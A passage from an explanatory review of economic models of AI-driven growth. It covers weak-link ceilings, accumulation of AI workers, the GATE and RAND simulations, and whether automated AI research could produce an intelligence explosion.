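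New procedures can raise the ceiling by turning physical tasks into remote ones, as when a video appointment replaces a clinic visit or software diagnoses a broken boiler from a photograph. If such changes raised the remote share from 34% to 50%, the ceiling would rise from 1.19 to 1.35 times present output at σ = 0.3, and from 1.52 to 2 times at σ = 0.5.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti for leaving out several such possibilities. Coey expects companies to aim their research at whichever tasks are holding production back, because that research would pay best. He also thinks people and AI may do many of the remaining tasks together. For example, an electrician could wear a camera so that an AI system can identify the fault and look up the regulations while she does the wiring. The ceiling is proportional to the amount of other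 work that gets done, so if AI assistance made everyone in a physical job 20% more productive, the ceiling would rise by 20%, whatever the value of σ.

Coey also suggests adding a separate stock of digital workers that grows with investment. This might well change Jones and Tonetti's simulations of long-run growth, but it can't change the 18%, because that calculation already assumes infinite cognitive output.

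### Would robots remove it?

Robots that could do everything people do with their hands would remove the ceiling, because both kinds of work could then grow together, and doubling R and M would double output. Even robots with limited skills would help. The US has about 109 million people's worth of work that isn't remote, so adding 11 million robots that could each do an average person's share of it would raise the ceiling by a tenth.

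Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues that physical work could take a long time to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks that are easy for people, such as walking across a cluttered room or picking up an egg, are hard for machines, while mathematics is easier for many machines than for people. Bara estimates that reasoning takes 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second, and controlling a robot takes 10^15 to 10^18. In a numerical example where computing power grows by 22% a year, machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years but physical work only after 92.

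The 80-year gap depends on faulty assumptions. Computing power from AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the same example takes 2.5 years for cognitive work and 20 for physical work. Bara also appears to use an estimate of the world's computing power per second as if it were the total for a year, which understates it about 30-million-fold. With that corrected, the same growth rate would provide enough computing power for all of America's physical work in about seven years, if robots could use every AI chip in the world. The preprint is still right in theory that people keep some of the work for as long as any essential physical task is too expensive to automate. But its numbers, once corrected, suggest that computing power is less of an obstacle than building capable robots and teaching them what to do.

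A few tasks could also hold output back long after robots had learned most of the others. Jones and Tonetti's examples are calming a patient with dementia during a bad night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. If machines did 95% of all tasks with infinite productivity and people had to do the last 5%, output would be 3.6 times its present level if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.3, and 20 times if it were 0.5.

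## What share of all work must be automated before growth becomes explosive?

No single share of work is enough to make growth explosive, because the speed of automation matters as much as its extent. If AI took over half of what people now do within four or five years, output could grow by about 30% a year while the change lasted. If the same change took 40 years, it would add only two to four percentage points to annual growth. Growth would then slow unless AI could do every task production needs.

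Automating a fixed set of tasks raises output but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. If unlimited remote work raised US output by half, growth could be about 50% for one year or about two percentage points higher for 20 years, depending on how long the change took. Growth would then return to its old rate. Lasting explosive growth requires a self-reinforcing process.

### When output can buy workers

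Many countries save about a fifth of what they produce and invest it in buildings and equipment. With a fixed number of workers, each round of investment adds less output than the one before. But if savings could also buy workers, an economy could double its workers, buildings and equipment together. Output and savings would then double too, so the next doubling would take no longer than the last.

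This accumulation argument is central to Davidson's 2021 report, and Erdil and Besiroglu give a simple version of it. They start from the output equation used earlier, Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3, and hold technology, A, constant. A country saves a fraction s of its output and spends a fraction f of those savings on AI workers, which cost c each. Before wear, it gains

new AI workers a year = s · f · Y / c

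new capital a year = s · (1 − f) · Y

Once AI workers far outnumber people, both stocks settle into growing at the same rate, and so does output:

g = s · A · (f/c)^0.7 · (1 − f)^0.3

Nothing on the right-hand side of the equation changes as the economy gets bigger, so growth doesn't slow. Growth is fastest when 70% of savings go to AI workers.

Using US figures, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30% a year if c, the cost of an AI worker, is below s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of its output that a country saves. At their estimate of $15,000 per AI worker, a country has to save only about 20% of its output, which is normal in the West. The second column of the table applies their condition to other costs. The third assumes that AI workers last about three years, as AI chips might, and that other capital wears out at 5% a year.

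| Cost of an AI worker | Growth if nothing wears out | Growth if AI workers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | none |
| $30,000 | 18% | none |
| $15,000 | 30% | 9% |
| $7,500 | 49% | 26% |
| $3,750 | 79% | 56% |

"None" means that AI workers wear out faster than savings can replace them, so the economy still depends on people. Erdil and Besiroglu do not include wear in their main result, but they note that if everything wore out at 30% a year, a country would have to save 40% of its output, as some East Asian countries have done. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect the cost of computing to halve every two and a half years. At that pace, three years of falling prices would make up for the wear in the table.

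The $15,000 estimate could be too high or too low. It assumes an H100 is twice as fast as Epoch AI lists, which makes AI workers look too cheap. But it also includes the cost of running a brain's computation around the clock, although an AI worker only has to match an eight-hour day. Correcting both would lower the cost to about $10,000. The brain's computing speed is a larger source of uncertainty. If a brain performs 10^16 operations a second instead of 10^15, the cost is $150,000, and Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth would then be unlikely at current prices.

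Their figure also leaves out robots. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost about $100,000 each, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would be around 7% before accounting for wear. Mass production could make robots much cheaper, but nobody knows by how much. *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes the related point that once machines do all the work, growth depends on how fast an economy's physical capital can reproduce itself.

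The model also requires far more investment than companies make today. The growth rates in the table assume that 14% of output goes to AI workers every year, while spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching 1% of world output. At 1%, the same equation gives growth of about 7% before subtracting wear. After subtracting it, the AI workforce would stop growing relative to the economy long before it could replace all human workers.

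Demand could also limit growth. More human workers normally means more people to feed and house, so an economy can grow by making more of the same things. With AI workers, the extra output has to raise consumption per person instead, and people may not want ten times as much of what they already have. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth harder if AI didn't also speed up research. But they argue that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply its output many times without any new technology.

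### What new ideas add

Davidson's fuller argument also includes technological progress. Ideas get harder to find, so research has diminishing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates by Bloom and colleagues to calculate that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25% (a factor of 2^0.32). Doubling workers, capital and research together therefore multiplies output by about 2.5. Because output more than doubles, the economy can double its inputs faster each time, and growth speeds up.

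In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, the growth rate rises by about 25% each time output doubles. At that strength, new ideas could make fast growth explosive, but they wouldn't make a slow economy's growth explosive within a lifetime. Starting from 2% a year, growth would take roughly 145 years to reach 30%, by which time output would be almost 5,000 times larger. Starting from 30%, output would become infinite in about ten years. That is impossible, so something the equation leaves out would stop growth first.

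Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They report that Davidson gave explosive growth a 30% chance if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI. Both estimates rely on equations fitted to economies that have never grown anywhere near 30% a year, except when catching up or recovering.

### When AI does only part of the work

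Growth can be explosive for a while even if people keep some of the work. Suppose people still do a fraction h of all tasks, AI does the rest at negligible cost, and everyone whom AI displaces moves to the remaining tasks. In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, output then rises by a factor of

(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If people keep 10% of tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. The ceiling would be only tenfold if nobody moved, but here ten times as many people work on each remaining task.

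Each time the share of tasks left to people (h) halves, output rises by a factor of 2.7 if σ is 0.3 and 4 if σ is 0.5, so growth depends on how often h halves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that h in US business fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, halving about every 41 years. In their model of a much faster future, h halves every 17 years at first.

| σ | Growth if h halves every 41 years | Every 17 years | Every 4 years | Halving time needed for 30% growth |
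|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4% | 6% | 28% | 3.8 years |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 8% | 41% | 5.3 years |
| 0.61 | 4.4% | 11% | 55% | 6.7 years |

On these figures, explosive growth would require tasks to be automated at least six times as fast as they have been since 1950, and about eleven times as fast if σ is 0.3. This growth would end once AI ran out of tasks to take over. If people always kept 5% of tasks, growth of 30% a year could last about 16 years at σ = 0.3, or 23 years at σ = 0.5.

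Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than the accumulation argument, because it assumes an almost unlimited supply of AI labour. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. If AI could do everything but never supplied more than nine times as much labour as people do, output could rise at most tenfold. Displaced workers would also have to retrain as quickly as AI took over their old jobs. If h halved every four years, many people would have to change jobs several times in a career.

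### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE (2025)* is a larger model that combines accumulation with gradual automation. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. More computing power lets AI do more kinds of tasks and supplies more AI labour for each task. Output rises, and part of it pays for more chips. The model includes limits on energy and the cost of expanding factories quickly. Investment follows the path that gives people the most consumption over time, with future consumption counting for less.

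Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with GATE's standard settings, world output can grow by more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% when AI can do about 50% to 70% of tasks. These shares describe what AI can do, which may be more than companies use it for.

Much of the 20% growth at such a low level of automation could be a one-time rise in output that happens quickly. With GATE's standard σ of 0.61, the formula above implies that automating 30% of tasks would raise output to as much as 2.5 times its original level, equivalent to five years of 20% growth. AI also continues to take over more tasks during this period. If automation reached 30% slowly, growth at that point would be much lower.

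Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less; investors think there is an even chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks; and displaced workers don't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asia grew in its best years of the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive only around full automation.

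GATE's near-term results are clearly wrong. With its standard settings, the model gives growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so even an enormous investment pays off if it brings full automation forward. It is still around 15% of world output when the model limits how much developers earn from research and makes investors uncertain.

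Potlogea and Ho can't say which missing factor explains the gap between these figures and real investment. They suggest that companies may fear regulation or taxes, or may not know what physical tasks would cost to automate. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But the gap also weakens the growth results, which depend on the higher investment. An economy that spent a small fraction as much would have fewer AI workers for each task and would automate more slowly.

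Other omissions lower GATE's growth projections. The model leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, and it rules out very rapid improvements in AI software unless the whole economy grows just as rapidly. Its results are most useful for showing that moderate frictions slow growth without bringing it back to normal.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti get much slower growth from a model that also contains a feedback loop, in which more output leads to more ideas, and those ideas improve machines and increase automation. In the model, companies switch a task to machines when machines become cheaper than people. The switch brings no immediate gain because the two cost the same at that moment. The gain comes later, as machines improve at the task at least three percentage points a year faster than people do.

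Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list about 150 tasks essential to each industry and estimate when machines took over each one, a step they call heroic. By this measure, machines already did 81% of tasks in US business in 2023, while growth remained around 2%. GATE's 30% is consistent with this because it covers only the work that people do now. If AI took over 30% of that work, Jones and Tonetti's share would rise from 81% to about 87%.

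In their account, at least 87% of the productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if companies had automated no further tasks after that year, however much existing machines improved. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's observation that a desk computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive.

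Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures, both with σ at 0.3. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060.

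The fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2% a year, which didn't happen, so its result is better read as growth approaching 10% about 20 years after the whole economy begins to improve like computers. The numbers also change from draft to draft. In slides from May 2026, Jones puts growth in this simulation at 13% in 2040.

Long-run growth depends on whether the last few tasks are ever automated. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes even in the slow simulation, though only after many decades. The two paths are almost identical for the first 75 years of that simulation, so economists couldn't tell from growth figures in that period which path the economy was on.

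In between, people always do something, but their share shrinks towards zero. Growth then explodes if a measure of feedback, Φ, exceeds 1:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

In the slow simulation, people improve at 0.5% a year, the automation rate is 1.7% and output grows at 3%, so Φ is just under 1. Growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but only after a very long time. In the fast simulation, the automation rate is 4% and Φ is about 2.

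### Assistive and autonomous AI

The RAND comparison mentioned earlier comes from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025). Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the US economy from 2025 to 2045, each with a different combination of assumptions. In one scenario, AI only helps people with their work. In the other, it can replace any worker or researcher, and companies can run as many copies as they can afford.

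| Future | Average growth a year | Median growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| AI assists people | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| AI works autonomously | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Assistive AI adds only 0.2 points because people still limit both production and research. Autonomous AI removes that limit, but the median result is still far below 30%. The results depended most on assumptions about how many AI workers a unit of computing power could run and how much companies invested in computing, which Sytsma varied from 0.3% to 10% of GDP. In about 2% of simulations, autonomous AI was so inefficient or so short of computing power that the economy grew slightly less than with assistive AI.

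A few extreme simulations raise the averages. Autonomous AI makes the economy 3.6 times as large by 2045 on average, but the gap between the two median growth rates compounds to only about 1.7 times. Growth also speeds up over the 20 years, so it can be very fast near the end even if the 20-year average is low.

The lowest well-known forecast is Daron Acemoglu's. Jones and Tonetti report that he estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Sytsma gives his range as 0.10 to 0.16 points, and Potlogea and Ho say he expects AI to add less than 2% to GDP over ten years. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 points a year instead. Acemoglu's estimate is close to Sytsma's result for assistive AI, and it is of little use for predicting what would happen if AI could replace workers across the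 economy.

### Why the results differ so much

| Model | σ between tasks | Investment a year | Work that AI can do | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | doesn't matter | 14% of output in AI workers | everything | 30% |
| GATE, standard settings | 0.61 | 24% of world output in AI at first | a rising share, up to everything | over 20% at 30% of tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | 0.3 | 20% of output in all capital | a share that rises quickly | nearly 10% in 2040 |
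| Jones and Tonetti, slow | 0.3 | 20% of output in all capital | a share that rises slowly | 2.5% in 2075 |
| Sytsma, autonomous | AI and people are interchangeable | 0.3–10% of output in computing | everything | 4.6% a year (median) |
| Sytsma, assistive | AI only helps people | 0.3–10% of output in computing | nothing alone | 2.0% a year |

The value of σ gets the most attention. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and suggest that values below about a third may be implausibly low. Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 is just below that, but it is narrower than the elasticity in those estimates, as explained earlier.

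Their historical data give some support to a low value. If machines took over tasks as fast as ChatGPT estimated, a σ of 0.5 would imply that productivity from all other sources, including people getting better at their tasks, fell by at least 0.9% a year, which is hard to believe. But this evidence depends on ChatGPT's estimate. If it overstated past automation by a factor of two, a σ of 0.5 would no longer imply such an implausible decline.

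A higher σ alone wouldn't produce GATE's results. Changing only σ in Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, to GATE's 0.61, raises Φ from about 1 to 1.6. Growth would then explode eventually, but only after about 80 years, according to a rough formula in their appendix. The formula probably underestimates the delay, since it gives 23 years for the fast simulation, compared with about 40 in the full model.

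The speed of automation makes a bigger difference. At σ = 0.3, growth is 2.4% if the human share of work halves every 41 years and 28% if it halves every four. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, argues that AI systems that learn many tasks at once have broken with the historical trend, and that the data end too early to show it. The post forecasts robots able to do general labour by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Any remaining weak links, such as energy, would then have little to do with human labour, and σ between human and machine tasks would no longer matter.

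That conclusion follows if the robots arrive, but the date is one blogger's forecast, based largely on AI's progress at cognitive tasks. Jones uses self-driving cars to show how long physical tasks can take to automate. Driverless cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, more than 20 years ago, and people still do most of the driving.

That speed depends partly on investment and on how capable the AI is. Sytsma's autonomous AI can do any job, but growth stays modest in most of his simulations because companies can't run enough of it. Automation is rapid in GATE because simulated spending on AI reaches sums that no investor has offered. Acemoglu's estimate and Sytsma's assistive AI scenario assume much less capable systems, which would give companies little reason to spend so much.

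### Benjamin Jones's objection

Even very capable AI might not produce 30% growth if governments restrict it or some steps can't go faster. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the economist Benjamin Jones (not Tonetti's co-author) as one of several people who have suggested that regulation might hold growth back. A government could limit the training of large models, stop companies from using certain data, or require a human doctor or judge to approve what AI does. If production required that approval, the law would create a weak link that adding more AI couldn't remove.

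Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the rewards for evading such laws would be enormous. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting some machines, but smugglers got both out of the country, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Countries would also fear falling behind militarily. And better software keeps reducing the computing power a given AI system needs, so controls on large data centres would become less effective over time. They conclude that regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

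The reply is stronger against a permanent ban than against a long delay. The British controls lasted about 60 years, but much shorter-lived AI laws could still matter, because 30% growth requires the human share of work to halve every four to seven years. If hospitals, courts and building inspectors took 20 years to accept AI, the economy could end up just as large without ever growing explosively. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that regulation may delay AI's effects, but doubt it could keep growth at historical rates for several decades.

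Benjamin Jones has also argued, in a 2025 paper that Jones and Tonetti cite, that bottlenecks may limit growth even if AI automates research and development. A laboratory with a million AI researchers may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. The accumulation argument partly answers this, because it gives 30% growth without new technology, but only if AI workers are cheap, companies invest about 14% of output in them, and they can do every job, including the physical ones. If any of those conditions fails, explosive growth would depend much more on research, which bottlenecks may limit.

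## Would superintelligent workers be needed in smaller numbers?

Superintelligent workers could transform an economy in much smaller numbers than average ones, mainly because of the research they could do. Five million AI workers spread across every occupation would equal about 0.14% of the world's workforce and raise world output by roughly 0.1%. If all five million did AI research instead, they would outnumber the people working on the most advanced AI by at least 500 to one. There are probably fewer than 10,000 such researchers, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours.

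Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer may already have enough chips to run millions of AI researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. The direct effect of these researchers on GDP would be small, because software is only about 2% of the US economy. Their indirect effect could be very large if they found ways to run more and better AI researchers on the same chips.

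### When research speeds itself up

Suppose that AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let W be the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so that W doubles whenever software becomes twice as efficient. A standard model gives the growth rate of W as

g = c · E^λ / W^β

where E is research effort and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra researchers help. At 1, twice as many researchers work twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, because each doubling of W divides the pace by 2^β. AI researchers supply all the effort, so E grows in step with W, and the equation becomes

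g = c · W^(λ − β)

Researchers usually give the ratio r = λ/β, which is the number of times the AI workforce doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The figures Erdil and Besiroglu use imply an r of only 0.32 for the economy as a whole, but r may be above 1 for AI software.

Chan and colleagues work through a case in which growth accelerates. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, though the uncertainty ranges for two extend below 1. Averaging the underlying figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of the workforce takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace for training efficiency, the ninth takes two weeks. After that, the workforce is 512 times its original size and research is more than ten times as fast.

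For computer chess, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a published estimate of r = 0.83, which is below the threshold of 1. If AI research behaved the same way, with λ at 1, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last.

| Case | λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
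| Accelerating (Chan and colleagues) | 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| Accelerating, same r but λ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 1 month | 21 months |
| Steady | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| Fading (computer chess) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 115% | 14 months | 6.4 years |

The second row corrects λ, because a value of 1.40 is hard to believe. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort among the things that slow research down. The correction adds only a few months if r stays the same.

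The last row shows that progress can be fast even while it is slowing. After six and a half years, the same chips could run 512 times as many researchers, which would turn two million into about a billion. Nobody knows whether efficiency can double nine more times, as every row assumes.

80,000 Hours gives a simpler example. The number of AI systems a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year, so three years of progress multiplies it by about 27. In March 2025, Tom Davidson estimated that automating AI research would most likely fit about three years of progress into one. If so, ten million AI workers would become 270 million within a year, without any new chips.

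If the extra 260 million could do any job and spread across the world as people do, the first-order rule implies they would raise world output by about 5%, but if they all stayed in AI research, output would hardly change at first.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that superintelligent workers would probably not be needed in smaller numbers. It measures AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. The efficiency of AI software and the effort spent improving it have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has taken a doubling of effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For self-improvement to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15%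 a point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider that an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain would mean that each point raised productivity by only 9%. Reaching 15% per point would have required a ninefold gain. The 9% is an average over the whole period, though, and each point probably adds more now than it did in early 2025, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

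Chan and colleagues put more weight on the direction of change. They argue that companies will probably automate AI research before most other work, because it happens on computers, has clear measures of success and takes place inside the companies that know most about AI. Anthropic reports that AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If automation continues at this pace and r is above 1, an intelligence explosion could follow within a few years. Each step is plausible, but the estimates of r come from years when computing power was also growing quickly. Some gains credited to better software may have depended on having more chips. If so, r is lower when the number of chips is fixed.

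Tadepalli also questions the standard model's assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates progress in efficiency, which is how much research a chip produces on tasks AI can do, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

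An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks without supplying more labour. Each has its own version of r, and the lower one determines whether an explosion happens. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower r in 80% of the simulations.

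The capability figure may be too high. It implies that each time the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles, AI takes over 60% of the research work that still needs people. METR found that this length doubled every 131 days from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, AI should have taken over about two thirds of the remaining human work between March and August 2026. By Anthropic's figures, it took over about a quarter. Putting that slower rate into Tadepalli's formula lowers the capability estimate from 3.45 to just under 1. The data can't settle the matter, because they cover only five months at one company that rated its own work. AI may also be able to do more than the company lets it do alone. But the result suggests that capability could also be the constraint that prevents an explosion.

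### Feedback across the whole economy

Advances in other sectors can help AI research sustain an explosion. Better software helps engineers design chips, better chips run more software, and higher economic output pays for more of both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one model. In the model, growth becomes explosive when the feedback between research sectors, plus the money growth provides for further research, outweighs diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere makes output infinite within six years.

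The same researchers give more detail in a column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If AI took over 13% of workers' tasks in every sector, that would be enough for explosive growth, and 8% would double the normal growth rate. These thresholds are much lower than those in the models discussed earlier, largely because they assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which means no task can be a weak link. Davidson and colleagues think weak links matter, but find that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

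Crossing the threshold might not produce visible growth soon. Davidson and colleagues note that when feedback is only just strong enough, output could take many decades to explode. Similarly, in the equation for AI researchers, with r at 1.02 and λ at 1, research would take about 25 years to become ten times as fast. The workforce would have doubled about 170 times by then, which is physically impossible, so progress would run into some other limit first. For an explosion to matter in practice, r has to be well above 1.

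### What could hold research back?

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on training that didn't directly produce a public model, and researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If thinking is a third of research and nobody adds computing power for experiments, the ceiling formula used for remote work applies here. An unlimited number of researchers would make research 1.5 times as fast if σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, is 0.5, and 3.4 times as fast if it is 0.75.

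Nobody has a good estimate of that σ. Published estimates range from zero to above 1, and above 1 there would be no ceiling. Chan and colleagues add that the answer depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in very large models. If each experiment has to grow as fast as the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. More efficient software wouldn't remove this obstacle, because it improves experiments and full-scale training by the same proportion.

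When a shortage of chips limits the number of experiments, adding a million mediocre researchers would mainly lengthen the queue for chips, but better researchers could still make more discoveries. A researcher whose ideas work one time in ten needs ten experiments, on average, to find a good one, while one whose ideas work half the time needs two. If superintelligent researchers had much better judgement, they could get several times as many discoveries from the same chips.

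AI's research judgement is improving but still has gaps. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. If even a few such tasks were essential, people would remain a bottleneck.

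AI could also speed up only part of the work of building a model. Suppose two processes each require half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer required any computation, the total would fall only by half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

Some steps also take time however many researchers there are. The longest training runs can last three months or more. In the accelerating case above, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than that, so either a single run would have to deliver several doublings or the gains would have to come from improving existing models. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that capability can't become infinite on a particular date unless the time between generations shrinks rapidly towards zero. With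 a fixed time between generations, capability could still grow faster than exponentially if each generation brought a larger proportional improvement than the one before. A minimum of a few months per generation therefore doesn't rule out very rapid progress, but it makes large jumps from one model to the next more important.

A shortage of training data could limit which kinds of work AI gets better at. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI can generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, because a computer can check the answers, but in biology checking often requires a real experiment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise predicts that research will speed up more in mathematics and computer science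 than in drug development or particle physics.

This matters for GDP because AI systems could become superhuman at improving software without becoming good at much else. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A company might then run a billion AI programmers, but total output would rise only slightly because none of them could manage a building site or negotiate a contract.

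### From thinking to building

Even broadly superintelligent AI couldn't raise output indefinitely by thinking alone. 80,000 Hours points out that without robots, an extra chip would eventually earn less than it cost, because people would already have all the expert advice they could use. In a review of the research, the economists Trammell and Korinek reach the related conclusion that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even if AI did no research, whereas automating research alone might not.

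Superintelligent remote workers could still do a lot to automate physical work by designing robots and chips, planning factories, writing the software that runs the machines, and testing many designs in simulation. But they couldn't mine copper or pour foundations, and a person or machine would have to run a new bearing for ten thousand hours to find out whether it lasts that long. A design that took an AI an afternoon might take a machine shop several weeks to make, and the first version would probably have faults that only appeared in use.

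Until there are enough robots, people would have to do this work under AI direction, like the electrician with a camera described earlier. Many physical jobs take years to learn, but expert guidance at each step could make displaced office workers useful much sooner.

Even if all of those office workers moved and became as productive as experienced workers, the ceiling on US output at σ = 0.5 would be only 2.3 times its present level. For output to rise tenfold, each physical worker would also have to become more than four times as productive. Better instructions might achieve part of that by reducing mistakes and idle time, but most of it would have to come from new machinery, which the same workers would first have to build. While building it, they would produce less of everything else, so output of consumer goods could fall at first.

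Car makers produce about 90 million vehicles a year, and 80,000 Hours estimates that their factories could instead produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. About 2.6 billion people do work other than knowledge work. If each robot did one person's job and none wore out, matching that workforce would take 26 years at the lower rate and less than three at the higher one. Robots that worked around the clock could do it in a third of the time. These figures leave out the years it would take to design a capable robot, convert the factories and expand the supply of motors, batteries and chips.

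Once robots did all the physical work, growth would depend on how fast machines could build copies of themselves and of the power stations and chip factories they need. Fruit flies reproduce a brain and a working body in about a week, so physics allows very fast reproduction. But we can't infer much from this about how soon engineers could build an industrial system that reproduces at anything close to that speed.

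Chips could link the two kinds of expansion. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. 80,000 Hours cites evidence that doubling investment in chips has historically led to five times as much computing power. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the Oxford research institute Forethought, gives rough odds that each kind of feedback could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The odds are judgements, with no calculation given in the article, but their order makes sense. Chip production has the highest odds but is also the slowest of the three, because factories take years to build.

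### How far can quality stand in for numbers?

There is a rough exchange rate between better AI and more AI. Cunningham and colleagues write the effective supply of AI labour as

K · C^γ

where K is the computing power that runs the AI, C is its capability, and γ is 0.15 to 0.3. At those values, each extra point on the ECI is worth 16% to 35% more copies. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 would make one copy of the newer model worth between 11 and 120 copies of the older one. Another hundredfold gain would take a further 15 to 31 points.

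That range is wide and comes from combining two older studies that used different tasks and models. The exchange rate also makes sense only for work that both models can do.

A smaller head count also doesn't necessarily mean fewer chips. If a system that does the work of a hundred people needs a hundred times as much computing power as one that does the work of a single person, companies save nothing by using it for ordinary work. They might still prefer it for research, where one better idea can be worth more than a hundred average ones, and where good judgement is especially valuable because experiments are scarce.

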